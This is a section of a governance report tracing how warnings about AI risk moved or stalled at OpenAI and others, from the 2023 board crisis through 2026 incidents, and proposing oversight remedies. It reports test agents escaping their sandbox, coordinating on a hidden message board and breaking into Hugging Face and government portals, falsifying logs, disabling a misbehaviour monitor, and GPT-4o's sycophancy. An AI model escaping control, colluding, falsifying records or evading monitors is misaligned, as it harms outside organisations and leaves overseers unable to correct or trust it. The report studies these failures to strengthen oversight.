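Carlucci and colleagues worked from published plans, so they could only predict where oversight might fail. A few real cases have enough dates on record to trace a warning from the person who first had it to the point where it stopped. Most of these cases happened at OpenAI, but that is poor evidence that its oversight is worse than its competitors', because the company has published a long account of its worst incident and California is suing it over the same events.

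### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Accounts differ on what Altman had told the directors before the dismissal.

Helen Toner, one of the three, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge how well those processes worked. By her account, two executives described their own experiences with Altman to the board in October 2023 and supplied documents. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former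 director, wrote in The Economist that several senior leaders had privately raised grave concerns with the board.

OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman disagreed with Toner's recollection, saying that he had discussed release plans with the board and that the model behind ChatGPT had already been available for about eight months.

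Both sides could be partly right, because the review explains why the board dismissed Altman, while Toner's complaint is about what the board was able to know. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which doesn't show whether the lawyers compared Altman's statements about safety processes with the actual processes.

The ChatGPT story is the most famous part of Toner's account, but her claim that the board received inaccurate information about safety processes is probably far more serious. OpenAI regarded the ChatGPT launch as a minor research preview, and a chief executive might reasonably not have thought it a matter for the board. But directors can't sensibly set a limit on risk if they are wrong about which safety checks exist. If Toner is right, the chief executive had accurate information that the board lacked, and directors received it only when other executives bypassed him.

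Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a more recent Reuters investigation in which five people said staff concerns about security had reached OpenAI's executives and board. Employees had complained about overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. The sources also said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security review of each change.

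OpenAI replied that separate systems with restricted access protect its most sensitive projects, and that it regularly checks its internal tools. One source said that in August 2026 the company moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security infrastructure. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack a month earlier did more to prompt this move than years of warnings, but this depends on anonymous sources and nobody has confirmed the connection.

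### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's own review of 2 May 2025 is the only source on what happened inside the company.

According to the review, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, so nobody could quantify the testers' doubts. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and the review calls this the wrong decision.

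The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The testers' doubts had reached the people who decided, so a better reporting line wouldn't have helped here. The mistake was to treat users' approval as evidence against those doubts. To use invented numbers, if users preferred 70 percent of sound updates to the old model and 90 percent of flattering ones, a good result with users would make it slightly more likely that an update was flattering. OpenAI also thought that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem, so users' preference for flattery may have shaped both the model and the test results.

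In the managers' defence, a tester's feeling is also weak evidence. A company that halted every update somebody disliked would release very few, and this one could be reversed quickly. The case still illustrates well how qualitative warnings can get too little weight in a meeting where all the other evidence is scored.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's tests of hacking ability left their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates of most of the warnings before the break-in.

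| Date | Who knew what | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Nothing that ended the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to a hacking test and the message board | To let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. Leaders did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered | To take the service offline, rebuild it and close the known weaknesses |
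| 7 July | The same | To resume the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI read about it | To ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's responders to evidence that its own agents were involved | To stop the tests and tell Hugging Face |
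| 25 July | Executives were by now receiving regular reports | To end all training and use of the main model involved |

The team that made the May observation seems not to have passed it on, since OpenAI's chronology mentions no wider response. The UN's scientific panel on AI reached a similar view. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's account, in which engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. About eight weeks passed between the sighting and the discovery on 20 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

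The alert of 27 June is harder to explain as a failure of information. The tool worked, and the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board, but they advised that the test need not stop. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the likely reason for the advice, which California states in its complaint: OpenAI took the activity for part of the test. That mistake is easy to make in a hacking test, because the agents are meant to behave in ways that would be alarming anywhere else.

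In the terms of the control loop, the detector worked but the assessor applied the wrong standard. The case also shows a risk of giving stop authority to staff low in the organisation. Doing so makes a stop faster, but these responders had to judge an ambiguous event without, as far as anyone has said, knowing what another team had seen in May. Someone who knows that agents have recently been on the internet without permission would read an alert about strange network activity differently.

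By 5 July, at least some of OpenAI's responders had known about the agents' message board for eight days, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it. The leaders had evidence of a serious break-in to one service, and the company repaired that service. The rebuild also removed the message board, but agents set up a new one on 8 July, a day after the tests restarted. The repairs dealt with the weaknesses the leaders knew about, but the leaders didn't realize they also had to address the agents' cooperation, which made those weaknesses much more dangerous.

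### How OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack

OpenAI's own monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned agents interfering with OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI describes that interference as separate from the events that led to the break-in. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced after the intrusion into its systems, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

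Each company had part of the answer, but they didn't put the parts together when they were in touch on 17 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws the general lesson that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. In this case, one phone call with the right question would probably have been enough, but on 17 July OpenAI had no reason yet to ask it.

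The shutdown produced a smaller failure of the same kind. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models had stopped. On 29 July, someone found another version from that family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down. Anyone relying on the report during those six days would have believed that the shutdown was complete.

OpenAI says that teams across the company reported regularly to executives during the response, and that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee have roles in reviewing the remedies. Its chronology shows fairly precisely when the on-call staff knew about the agents, but gives no date on which the board first heard about them.

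### Company statements and independent findings

The broad facts of the attack are well established, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and outside investigators examined the agents' records. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main goal was to understand how the test scored them.

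The account of who knew what inside OpenAI comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues worked on METR's investigation, which did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it. The UN panel drew on the companies' disclosures and METR's work, so its agreement with OpenAI about the May sighting adds little independent support.

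The investigators disclose that they took no payment, but that they depend on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage others from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns influenced some of their judgements in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also report that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their findings, except where the text notes it.

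Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts assessed. All the falsification found was on a small scale, but it weakens the assumption that a company can always reconstruct events later from a complete log.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, such monitoring focused mainly on internal coding rather than research work like these tests. The claim is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine it. An alert also might not have led anyone to stop the test, since people received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

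California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth above safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI answered that it had investigated openly, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations. The two sides mostly agree on the facts of the June alert but disagree about whether the decision was reasonable.

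### Incidents discovered months later

Agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI knew of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later depending on the August date. By contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection, though it needed Hugging Face's help to understand its own evidence. Inc. Russia reports that California's complaint lists Australian government sites among the systems that agents entered.

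There were two delays. During the first, from June to August, OpenAI apparently didn't know. During the second, it knew but hadn't notified the government responsible for the portal, which therefore couldn't check for damage or warn anyone. A company may have good reasons to take a few days over such a notice, because a wrong or incomplete one also causes trouble, but it is hard to see what would justify a month.

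After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its past evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported on the first three at the end of July and dated the earliest activity to April. Anthropic therefore had the evidence for about three months before it ran the search, which took less than ten days.

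If each incident appeared in only one transcript, about one transcript in 35,000 contained an incident, and a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly have missed them all. Anthropic was right to search every transcript, but it had to know what to look for, and it apparently learned that from another company's accident. The first count from such a search is a minimum, as the rise from three to four illustrates.

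OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 17 September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of those four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Late discovery and late disclosure are different failures, and a report that doesn't separate them can't show whether the problem was in the monitoring or in the legal department.

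In another case, which began in public view, agents posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated summary that should be read with some caution. *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026), published later in October, describes an incident that affected one of the company's own detectors. Such an incident can stop a warning before it reaches anyone.

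### Pauses and postponed releases

Information did change some decisions. The earliest pause came after the attack, when OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), also AI-generated, describes this more broadly than the company does, as a pause in the development and testing of advanced models. A director who hears only that "training has been paused" may assume that everything has stopped.

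In early August, OpenAI restricted where Astra could run. On 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release and that some model work was still on hold. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the delay was short.

The levels can react very differently to one event, as the September pause shows. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI ended that run in under three hours. Five days later, it announced a wider pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. The same day, Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported the company's disclosure that agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways. The Associated Press linked the pause to those earlier interactions, while OpenAI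 attributed it in its report to the 20 September incident, though both may have contributed.

Infobae reports that California alleges this pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. OpenAI had said it would restart training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It may have installed them in five days, or it may have lowered its standard for what was enough. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the conditions for restarting and who judged that OpenAI had met them.

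On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the most encouraging of these cases because a test result changed a decision before customers had the model. The case also meets the main conditions for a workable limit on release.

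Shelving a release doesn't necessarily end internal use, and all the damage in July came from models inside the company. Inc. Russia also mentions reports of a delay to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has not confirmed that the incidents were connected to the delay.

### Where the signal stopped

The cases vary more than the phrase "information failed to reach the top" suggests. The table assumes that the accounts from Toner and the anonymous sources are accurate, although OpenAI disputes Toner's account and has responded to the anonymous sources.

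| Case | Who had the signal | Where it stopped | What got it moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 2023 | Altman and other executives | Below the board | Two executives went to the directors |
| Security complaints | Staff, executives and the board | At the top | Possibly the July attack |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Expert testers | At the release decision | Experience after release |
| Agents on the internet, May 2026 | One internal team | Apparently within that team | The July investigation |
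| Alert of 27 June 2026 | On-call staff | At their decision, and before it reached leaders | A different alert three weeks later |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, from August | Inside the company | Notice to the government |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Nobody, although the transcripts existed | In storage | Another company's disclosure |

In two of the seven cases, GPT-4o and the June alert, the decision-makers had the warning and misjudged it. Sending more reports upward would have done little for GPT-4o. It might have helped in June, if somebody higher up had been able to connect the alert with what the other team saw in May. There was no report to send about Anthropic's old transcripts.

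The warnings that changed decisions were mostly hard to ignore. A public attack on another company and a failed test before a release both forced a choice, while the sighting in May and the testers' unease about GPT-4o did not. This is consistent with ambiguous warnings being more likely to be lost as staff pass them up the hierarchy. But the pattern comes from a handful of cases selected partly because they went wrong, so it is weak evidence.

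Most incidents aren't available for comparison. Infobae reports California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of the cases public. If the figures are right, the company has disclosed about a third of the incidents it knows about, and the public knows nothing about any it has missed. The disclosed cases may also be unrepresentative, because incidents that involve outsiders are harder to keep private than quiet sabotage of an internal experiment.

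Disclosed incidents can't establish how often oversight fails either, because successful warnings rarely make the news. A company with a few known failures may handle 99 percent of escalations properly, or it may mishandle many without noticing. Using these incidents to compare companies is just as difficult. Pistillo and colleagues say that this year's incidents involved all the leading developers and all began in internal deployment, but a company that searches 141,000 transcripts will find more incidents than a company that searches none.

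Hindsight especially distorts judgments of the June decision. Suppose hacking tests set off 200 similar alerts a year and one of them precedes a real attack. Stopping every time would then cause 199 unnecessary stops for one useful one, which might still be worth it if the tests are easy to restart. OpenAI has not published the number of such alerts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff overlooked something obvious or made a reasonable bet they had made many times before.

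## Ways to reorganise oversight when tasks cannot be observed

In June, the on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue had to judge an ambiguous alert with only part of the evidence. Better judgement might have helped, but a company can also arrange its oversight to depend less on one person reading one alert correctly. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Remedy | Information that moves | Who gains power to act | Problem it addresses |
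|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict what agents may do | Permission lists go down, and requests for exceptions go up | The manager who owns the list | Nobody can fully check an open-ended task |
| Show senior people raw evidence and dissent | A few transcripts and written objections go up beside the summary | Directors, who can challenge the summary | Summaries lose the decisive detail |
| Let named people lower down stop work | A report goes up after each stop | Reviewers and on-call staff | Approval takes too long |
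| Tie building to checking | Unfinished reviews go to whoever approves the next step | The review team | Agents build faster than people can check |
| Require a written safety argument | The argument and its evidence go to a reviewer before training continues | Whoever may reject it | Work continues by default when evidence is missing |

### Narrower permissions for agents

If an agent may edit only one part of the codebase, may run only approved commands and may not access the internet, software can check much of what it does against a list of permitted actions. This moves some of the agent's work from the research laboratory cell of Ouchi's table to the tin-can factory cell.

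Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. In the invented weekly report above, the two-week permission exception that had been open since March would have closed on time under this system.

OpenAI tried broad restrictions after the Hugging Face attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused risky research workloads and assessed each one before letting it resume. It also cut standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when no one needs them. In mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting for safer environments, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

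In September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite the restrictions. The restrictions may still have been useful, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other attempts they prevented. OpenAI has since tightened them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the restricted environment or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

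Limited access can also reveal problems while they are small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group used inside the company. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests from these failures, began monitoring whole sessions and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

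Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors that can block actions usually stop one action at a time, so an agent can keep looking for another way. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an agent that made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated blocks should therefore pause the agent and alert a person, even though this slows some harmless work.

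Checking an agent's permissions also doesn't show whether its research is honest, because even an agent with no internet access can leave out an awkward experimental result.

### Raw evidence and written dissent

Senior people need some way to test the summaries they receive about work that a list can't govern. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written record of every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record includes who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone later adds the outcome. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through.

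Developers have to record dissent before executives decide, because a later record shows that people listened but not that the objection could have changed anything. Anthropic's board already receives internal comments on risk reports, but only after the executives have decided. The record also has to cover earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor, because these can make a release almost inevitable.

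Management shouldn't choose all the raw evidence that the board sees. A quarterly board paper could include six transcripts: the two that reviewers consider most serious, two that an auditor picks, and two drawn at random from flags that reviewers dismissed. At ten minutes each, they would take a director an hour to read. Two random transcripts are too few to measure anything, but they would show directors what a dismissed flag looks like.

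A board needs reports of individual cases of misbehaviour along with figures for how often it happens. OpenAI began publishing individual reports in September, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes one in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. This case shows what a model may do, but OpenAI said that the six reports did not indicate how often such things happen.

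The evidence must also be genuine, which is no longer safe to assume because agents have falsified records of their own actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them once they are written. This is probably the easiest improvement in the package to make. The larger burden is the time staff spend writing and answering objections.

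Nobody has published results from a decision record of this kind at an AI developer. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for such reviews, so they have a stake in the idea.

### A stop authority that people have used

Reviewers who see a danger need the power to act on it before the record reaches a director. OpenAI adopted a useful default in August. Help Net Security reports that staff should pause an activity when an alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can dismiss the alert as false within 30 minutes. In June, before this rule, the on-call staff were unsure and let the test continue.

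A simple comparison supports this default. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *H* is the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* is the cost of pausing, a pause is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

If a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and could prevent $10 million of damage, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 0.5 percent. Most such pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, and if a company punishes staff for them, staff will soon pause less often.

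In the first public test of the rule, on 20 September, the flag and the review came quickly, but the run did not end until two and a half hours after the review began. Unless somebody had already paused the agent, the response missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

OpenAI has since worked on faster ways to stop AI runs. Its September guidelines recommend an alert that notifies an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express. In November it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool helps only if staff know who may use it, and Carlucci and colleagues found no one named in the developers' published documents as having that power.

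Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish a map of who holds each power to stop, who can override it, and who must hear about the override. For each power, they want evidence that someone has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer or, failing that, a plain admission that nobody has. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, which they don't treat as a score because many stops may reflect either alert reviewers or poor controls earlier on.

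A drill should be unannounced and take place at an awkward hour. It should measure the time until the agent has stopped, because the time until someone gives the order does not include the delays that follow.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give a team of outsiders the authority to halt three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents work outside a sandbox. All participating developers would contribute to a fund that pays the team. Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no developer that has yet said who outside the company can stop anything. They admit that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract, so they think the team's authority will eventually need legal backing. Legal powers also work only if the people who hold them are willing to use them. The Swiss financial regulator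 had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Time to build and time to check

Stopping one run doesn't help much if the company is already training the next model before anyone has understood the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to publish two durations for each new generation. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review. The team knows in advance that the review will cover what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

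The authors accept that checking may take as long as building, or longer. They are concerned about "review debt", which grows when a company trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the important problems in the previous one. They propose that each developer publish, in advance, a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next major step. The rule might require certain tests, a review of serious incidents, and a written decision to resolve or accept each known uncertainty.

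Review debt can grow quickly. Suppose a developer finishes a model every *b* days and its only review team needs *c* days for each one. If *c* is greater than *b*, model number *n* waits

(*n* − 1)(*c* − *b*)

days before its review begins. With the gap of about 110 days between major releases that Gomez and colleagues estimated, and an invented review time of 150 days, the second model waits 40 days and the tenth waits 360. A second team would remove the queue, but each review would still finish 40 days after the next model was ready.

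The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. Review debt depends on the interval between models, and a developer that trains three models at once can have a short interval even if each model takes a long time to build. Its two published numbers would look reassuring while its reviewers fell further behind, so developers should publish the interval as well.

Nobody seems to have adopted the two clocks, which Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed only in October, but companies have slowed down for related reasons. OpenAI said in August that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

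The main drawback is that a developer can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models put it at a disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to reduce this problem by asking a developer acting alone to publish only its numbers and its rule. Binding stops would take effect once a set number of developers had signed up.

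Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed pacing development by capability instead of time. Every company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each agreed limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. The two clocks are cruder, but an outsider with access to the logs could check them.

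### A written safety argument before training continues

Showing that safeguards are adequate requires an argument as well as test scores. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for this, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to deploy and also safe enough to develop, which it took to include training.

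In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because a model's behaviour may change unexpectedly at each new level of capability. By contrast, an aircraft designer usually makes a safety case for a more settled design.

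Suppose the argument includes the claim that agents in a run cannot reach the internet. The team would support it with the results of repeated escape attempts and state in advance that one successful escape would refute it. After an escape, the reviewer could stop the run without proving that the agents intended harm. A claim such as "the model is well aligned" is much harder to test. OpenAI's guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, help a little by asking developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further training. They also recommend keeping a model's reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

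The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A model that passes could still do damage when staff use it on the company's code, so internal deployment needs its own argument.

In November, seven weeks after its proposal, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, that it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and that a model must pass a safety review before it advances from research to internal use or from there to release. It said these requirements slow its releases. But its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group under the oversight of the board's committee, so it is unclear whether either body sees every case.

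OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on internal test results, and the news appeared on the same day as the guidelines, so the decision is not evidence that safety cases work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the plan would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

A safety case takes weeks of expert time, and the people who know enough to write it usually want the run to continue. So the reviewer should receive the strongest objection in a separate document by a different author. The reviewer also needs to know if AI agents drafted the safety case.

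### Measures for managers and auditors

A safety argument describes the controls at one moment, so managers also need to know whether those controls still work a month later. Carlucci and colleagues suggested most of the measures below. This report adds ways to count them and explains how they can mislead.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agent sessions that a monitor reads in full, reported separately for agents that can change training code or safeguards | The few sessions it misses may be the most dangerous |
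| Time from alert to action | Median time until a pause or repair, and the time for the slowest 5 percent | Reviewers can improve it by dismissing flags too quickly |
| Age of exceptions | Days since each temporary permission began, including renewals | Renewing a permission makes it look new |
| Reviewer load | Flags per reviewer per day, and the size of the backlog | It falls if someone makes the monitor less sensitive |

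Much of the detail behind these figures would help an attacker, or an agent trying to avoid detection. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing summaries of the decision records and giving the full evidence to an independent supervisor. The public would learn that a record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, which protects junior staff. A company could withhold information from the summary only if it stated why and for how long.

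The same split would work for the measures in the table. A company could publish that it recorded 120 major decisions in a quarter, that staff challenged 30 of them, and that eight changed as a result. An auditor would then read the 22 challenged decisions that didn't change and judge whether the company had answered the objections.

This depends on auditors getting the detail. Pistillo and colleagues report that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from the published version of the most extensive independent assessment so far, METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was also dropped midway through the assessment.

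### How much people have handed to agents

A company's monitoring figures can look good even as people there make fewer and fewer of the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies measure how much review and decision-making has passed to AI agents, and either report the results to the US government or publish them.

| Question | Candidate measure |
|---|---|
| Does anyone catch faults? | Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both monitors and people |
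| How fast do people respond? | Time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to repair |
| How independently do agents work? | Automation level from 0 to 5 for each type of task, marking any line of research in which agents lead every task |
| What can agents use without asking? | Computing power for experiments, and access to training runs and tests |
| Which decisions stay with people? | A list of reserved decisions, such as large training runs and internal deployments |
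| Do people judge for themselves? | Share of planted bad proposals that people reject |
| Do the limits hold? | A description of every case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

The share of planted flaws caught is the most valuable measure, because it tests the whole chain at once. Officials already test American airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. Medical laboratories must process test samples whose correct results they don't know. Reviewers and AI monitors may behave differently if they suspect a test, so they probably catch less in ordinary work than in these tests.

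The results are also noisy. If 20 of 100 planted flaws get through, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 13 and 29 percent. A fall to 12 the next quarter might be luck, so a manager shouldn't take it as proof of improvement or use it to justify cutting staff.

Response time matters most during a surge. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. Staff would work faster in an emergency, but the company might also let agents close flags themselves. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those flags separately, because otherwise a shorter response time could mean that people had stopped reviewing flags.

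A company-wide average can hide a project that agents run on their own. If agents lead 26 percent of the work overall, they may lead about a quarter of the work on every project, or all of the work on a few. The second pattern is more worrying if one of those projects trains the next model, so reporting by line of research is worth the extra effort.

So far these are only proposals, although Anthropic publishes overall automation levels. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

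### Too much information, or too much interference

Senior people who receive raw evidence may have too much to read, as Ackoff's managers did, or start doing their reviewers' jobs. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that vague sharing rules overwhelm recipients with material that lacks context or relevance to their decisions. The Forum's members are large AI companies, which have an interest in narrow reporting duties. The paper is about sharing between organisations, but its warning applies just as well inside one.

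Together, these changes should reduce how much reaches executives and the board. Old permissions expire without a meeting, and reviewers can stop an agent without asking an executive. The raw evidence adds perhaps an hour of reading a quarter, provided the board sets the limit in advance and requires anyone who adds a document to remove another.

Interference is harder to prevent. A director who reads an alarming transcript may want to phone the reviewer and settle the case personally. Directors could agree to ask questions, order an investigation or change a limit, but leave decisions on individual flags to staff. They should make an exception when the person responsible for the flag is the subject of the complaint.

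The Frontier Model Forum also points out that requiring people to report does not give a company the capacity to respond. If reviewers are already overloaded, the company should hire more of them before it adds another reporting requirement.

### Measures that become targets

Once managers' bonuses or a company's reputation depend on a number, people will find ways to improve it without improving safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect people to game their two clocks "from the day they matter". A developer could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues also compare people who face excessive personal blame to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to treat very sick patients.

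Tracking measures in pairs helps, because a trick that improves one often worsens another. Suppose a manager makes the monitor less sensitive, so that each reviewer's load falls from 60 flags a day to 30. If the share of planted flaws that the company catches also falls, from 80 to 60 percent, only the two numbers together show that the manager saved time by missing twice as many flaws.

The people being measured also shouldn't plant the flaws, do the timing or change the counting rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep raw logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change in how the numbers are counted. These precautions make gaming harder but won't end it, so companies should replace a measure when its results no longer match what auditors find in the transcripts.

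### Rules that reduce control

A more basic objection is that the package could reduce the company's control. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, distinguishes the visible structures of governance, such as committees and policies, from the ability to change what an AI system does. He suggests that regulatory pressure can add more of these structures while reducing that ability.

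Frimpong describes four ways this might happen. Authority may fragment as compliance, legal, security and technical staff each take a share. Committees may become symbolic if they can advise but not veto. Control may pass to outside suppliers whose systems the organisation can't inspect. Finally, authority may become paralysed. Frimpong has not tested the hypothesis, calls his propositions exploratory, and draws on settings such as banks and hospitals. Dependence on suppliers matters less for a company that builds its own models, but fragmentation is a serious risk when five remedies each bring new reviewers and owners.

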